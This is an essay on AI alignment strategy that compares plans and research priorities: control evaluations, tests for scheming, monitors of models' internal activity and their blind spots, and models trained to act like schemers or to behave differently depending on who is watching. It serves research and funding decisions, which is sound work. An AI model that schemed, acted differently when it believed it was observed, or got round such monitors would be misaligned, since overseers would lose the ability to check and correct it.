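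Someone also has to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether AI can forecast groups of related events whose outcomes are already known. Suppose ten banks in one country each have a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year. An AI that treated them as independent would put the chance that all ten fail at about one in ten trillion, even though a single financial crisis could cause them all to fail. An AI that makes this mistake shouldn't write safety assessments. Passing the test would be less conclusive, because there are long records of bank failures but none of how errors in alignment research are correlated.

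Lists like these can quickly become outdated. Anthropic's includes work on whether a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, but some models can now finish complicated tasks without writing out their reasoning. That makes monitoring a model's internal activity, which is also on the list, look more important. An advantage of this monitoring is that a model can't easily control its internal activity. But researchers usually have to train the monitors on invented examples of bad behaviour, so the monitors may miss real cases.

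### What a company can prepare before a handoff

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for Plan C relies on three kinds of experiment that a company can begin in its preparation phase. Control evaluations test whether safeguards would stop a hostile AI. Researchers can try remedies on "misalignment analogies", which are models that resemble a schemer in some way. Behavioural tests check whether an AI is ready for a handoff. Greenblatt thinks building good versions of these could be most of the difficulty.

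He also guesses, with low confidence, that half the value of misalignment analogies comes from AIs that began to scheme without anyone directly teaching them to, even if researchers set up the training to make this more likely. He guesses that a sixth comes from models that researchers trained to act like schemers, and the remaining third from more abstract likenesses, such as a model that expresses conservative opinions only when it is confident that the user is conservative. Such a model's behaviour depends on who it thinks is watching, even though it isn't plotting anything, and researchers can study many varieties of this behaviour with few resources.

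For tests that ask an AI to rediscover unpublished research, Redwood Research suggests using work by the research groups MIRI and CLR on some of the hardest conceptual questions. A company could also run a trial project a fifth as long as the period it expects after the handoff, to limit how far it must trust the AI beyond what it has tested. With AI working at 50 times human speed, the trial might cover work that would take many people several years.

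But people might need years to check the results of such a trial. Greenblatt expects the testing to depend on human labour and good taste, and AI can't easily replace either until people are ready to trust it. A company that leaves this work until its AI reaches Min-H will therefore have to do it during the few months when its experts have the least time.

He would leave other work to the companies, which already have a commercial interest in AI that follows instructions on short, easily verified tasks. He expects them to achieve this. Safety researchers can add more on long tasks whose results nobody can check quickly.

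### Work that only some plans need

*Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published the day after *AI 2040*, lists follow-up research. For verification, the project wants a way to convert data centres so that they can run existing AI but not develop new systems, audits that protect a company's secrets, and lie detectors developed openly enough that no single government or company controls them. It also wants to know whether governments could do anything soon that would make secret AI projects much harder.

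*Plan A* also calls for a better estimate of how much a shortage of computing power would slow AI research. Its best guess is that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion would take 6 times as long, with an 80 per cent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times. An explosion that would otherwise take six months would then take three years, with an interval of 21 months to four years. Every plan that limits compute depends on this figure, so a more precise estimate would be useful even if nobody adopted *Plan A*.

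The AI Futures Project would also like people to write equally detailed scenarios for rival plans, including an indefinite halt and an international project like the physics laboratory CERN. Until somebody does, these plans may contain contradictions that nobody has noticed. Writing the scenarios would take few resources and would help planners choose their first actions.

The plans that put theory or formal guarantees first mostly need better definitions, and so do other agendas. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the difficulty of turning vague worries into precise questions limits alignment research more than the difficulty of running experiments does. One example is defining deception precisely enough that a test for it would measure deception itself. Africa considered five agendas and reports that three of them, by their own account,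 lack the right precise questions.

MIRI's route needs an early start on human enhancement. Greenblatt thinks early work on whole brain emulation should include finding out how to tell whether it is promising enough to justify a huge investment.

### Which plans need which work

The table compares eight kinds of work across the plans. "First" means the work must be usable before people rely on automated researchers, or before a plan that avoids automated researchers can succeed.

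| Work | Security factor it mainly improves | Plans that need it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradable tests of alignment | Risk evaluation | Bootstrapping, *Plan A*, Plan C, working forward. A halt needs them before it can end | First |
| Predicting generalisation from easy to hard tasks | Risk evaluation and safety progress | Bootstrapping, *Plan A*, Plan C, working forward | First, at least roughly |
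| Combining correlated evidence | Risk evaluation | Bootstrapping, *Plan A*, Plan C, working forward. A halt needs it before it can end | First |
| Tests of readiness for handoff | Risk evaluation | Bootstrapping, *Plan A*, Plan C | Early versions first |
| Verification of international agreements | Capability restraint | *Plan A*, halt and enhancement, formal guarantees if gatekeepers are to be universal | First |
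| Agent theory | Safety progress | Theory first. Enhanced humans might also need it | Definitions first, proofs later |
| Formal specification | Safety progress | Formal guarantees, Orthogonal's version of theory first | People's choices about meaning first, details later |
| Human enhancement | All three, by providing better researchers | Halt and enhancement | First, because it replaces automated researchers |

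Work on evaluation appears in the most plans, which fits Anthropic's finding that test design is becoming the bottleneck. But counting plans is a crude way to rank research, because the plans aren't equally likely to happen and three of the four that need nearly all the evaluation work depend on automated research. If AI can't do alignment research safely, all three could fail, and work that looked like a distraction, such as verification for a halt, might matter most.

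### The case for leaving work to later AI

Some people in the field believe they will do most of the important safety research in a final rush, with help from powerful AI, so their current work hardly matters. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that people who say this may be short of ideas, but acknowledges that the reasoning has a certain logic.

Suppose a project would take a researcher a year, and in two years AI will be able to do it 50 times as fast, in about a week. A researcher who does the project today saves the field about a week of AI work, and gives up a year that could have gone to something the AI won't be able to do.

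In March 2026, Africa predicted that within 6 to 12 months AI would almost fully automate well-specified technical work in alignment, such as running standard tests on a new model or implementing a method from a published paper. Africa concluded that funders should stop paying mainly for people to do this work and instead pay for people who are good at choosing and formulating questions. Africa expected AI to make formulating questions about twice as productive, by serving as a partner to argue with, but foresaw no larger change within 18 months.

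Anthropic's August study supports the advice about technical work. Africa was less accurate about mathematics, which it tentatively expected to lag behind experimental machine learning by 6 to 12 months, so theory-heavy work would need humans for longer. At the time, the best model scored 37.5 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98 per cent. A funder who hired people in March to spend two years proving well-stated theorems would already regret it. Nobody has yet shown a similar jump in choosing what to prove, but anyone relying on that should check every few months whether it is still true.

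### What can't wait

People can't leave the first tests of an automated researcher to the researcher itself. If they don't know whether an AI is honest, they have no reason to trust a test of honesty that it designed. It can still write code for the test or suggest cases, because people can check those. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating a process that humans designed from automating research itself, including the ideas. Its author thinks researchers can already automate human-designed processes for many safety tasks, but doubts that present AI is good enough to automate the research itself.

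UK AISI also thinks automation may work for some parts of alignment and fail on others, and wants research to find out which. Until that is known, a plan to leave part of alignment to AI is partly a guess about whether AI can do it.

The AI may also come too late, in which case a project delayed to wait for it would never happen. This occurred one time in five in the illustrative forecast of arrival dates. Treaties and human enhancement would be slow even with AI's help.

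Even where AI will do nearly all the research, early human work can matter a lot if it makes the later research more usable. Suppose automated researchers produce the equivalent of 1,000 years of human work in a few months, but people can verify only a tenth of it. One more year of human research now would make little difference if it simply added to that total, but it would add 100 years of usable research if it produced a test that let people verify a fifth of the AI's work. This is the best reason to work on evaluation now, and it doesn't apply to developing one more training method when AI will soon produce hundreds.

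### A choice between two projects

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The first would develop better tests for scheming and raise the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points whichever plan people follow. The second would develop equipment for inspecting data centres. It would raise the chance by 20 points if governments agree to slow down, and by nothing if they don't.

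If the chance of an agreement is *p*, the inspection equipment is worth 20*p* points on average. The two projects are equally good when 20*p* = 2, or *p* = 10 per cent, and the inspection equipment is better above that. *AI 2040* estimates the chance at 5 to 20 per cent, so either project could be the better choice.

| Chance of an agreement | Gain from tests | Gain from inspection equipment | Best share for tests if the funder can split the money |
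|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 1 point | 80% |
| 10% | 2 points | 2 points | 50% |
| 20% | 2 points | 4 points | 20% |

The last column assumes diminishing returns, with each project's gain growing as the square root of its funding, so a quarter of the money produces half the gain. A funder who is unsure about *p* then has a good reason to fund some of each.

The threshold for *p* also depends on other assumptions. If there is an even chance that later AI would develop equally good tests in time, the tests are worth only 1 point, and the inspection equipment is worth more whenever *p* is above 5 per cent. If governments sign an agreement in two years but the equipment takes five years, the equipment may be worth nothing, however likely the agreement was.

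Good equipment might also make governments more willing to agree. Suppose *p* is 8 per cent, so the equipment seems to be worth 1.6 points, less than the tests. If having the equipment would raise *p* to 10 per cent, and an agreement would add 30 points even without the equipment, then the equipment's total value is 0.10 × 20 + 0.02 × 30 = 2.6 points, more than the tests.

Extra work may do the most good under a plan that doesn't have the best prospects. In 2025 Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a serious effort. He recommended concentrating on Plan C and on Plan D, in which a small team inside a company has little computing power or support. He considered how likely each situation was as well as how dangerous.

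A funder could also go wrong by considering only the worst case. Carlsmith imagines a discovery that lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world. People who insisted on a plan that would work even then might work mainly on highly coercive forms of world government, which would do a lot of harm if the discovery was never made.
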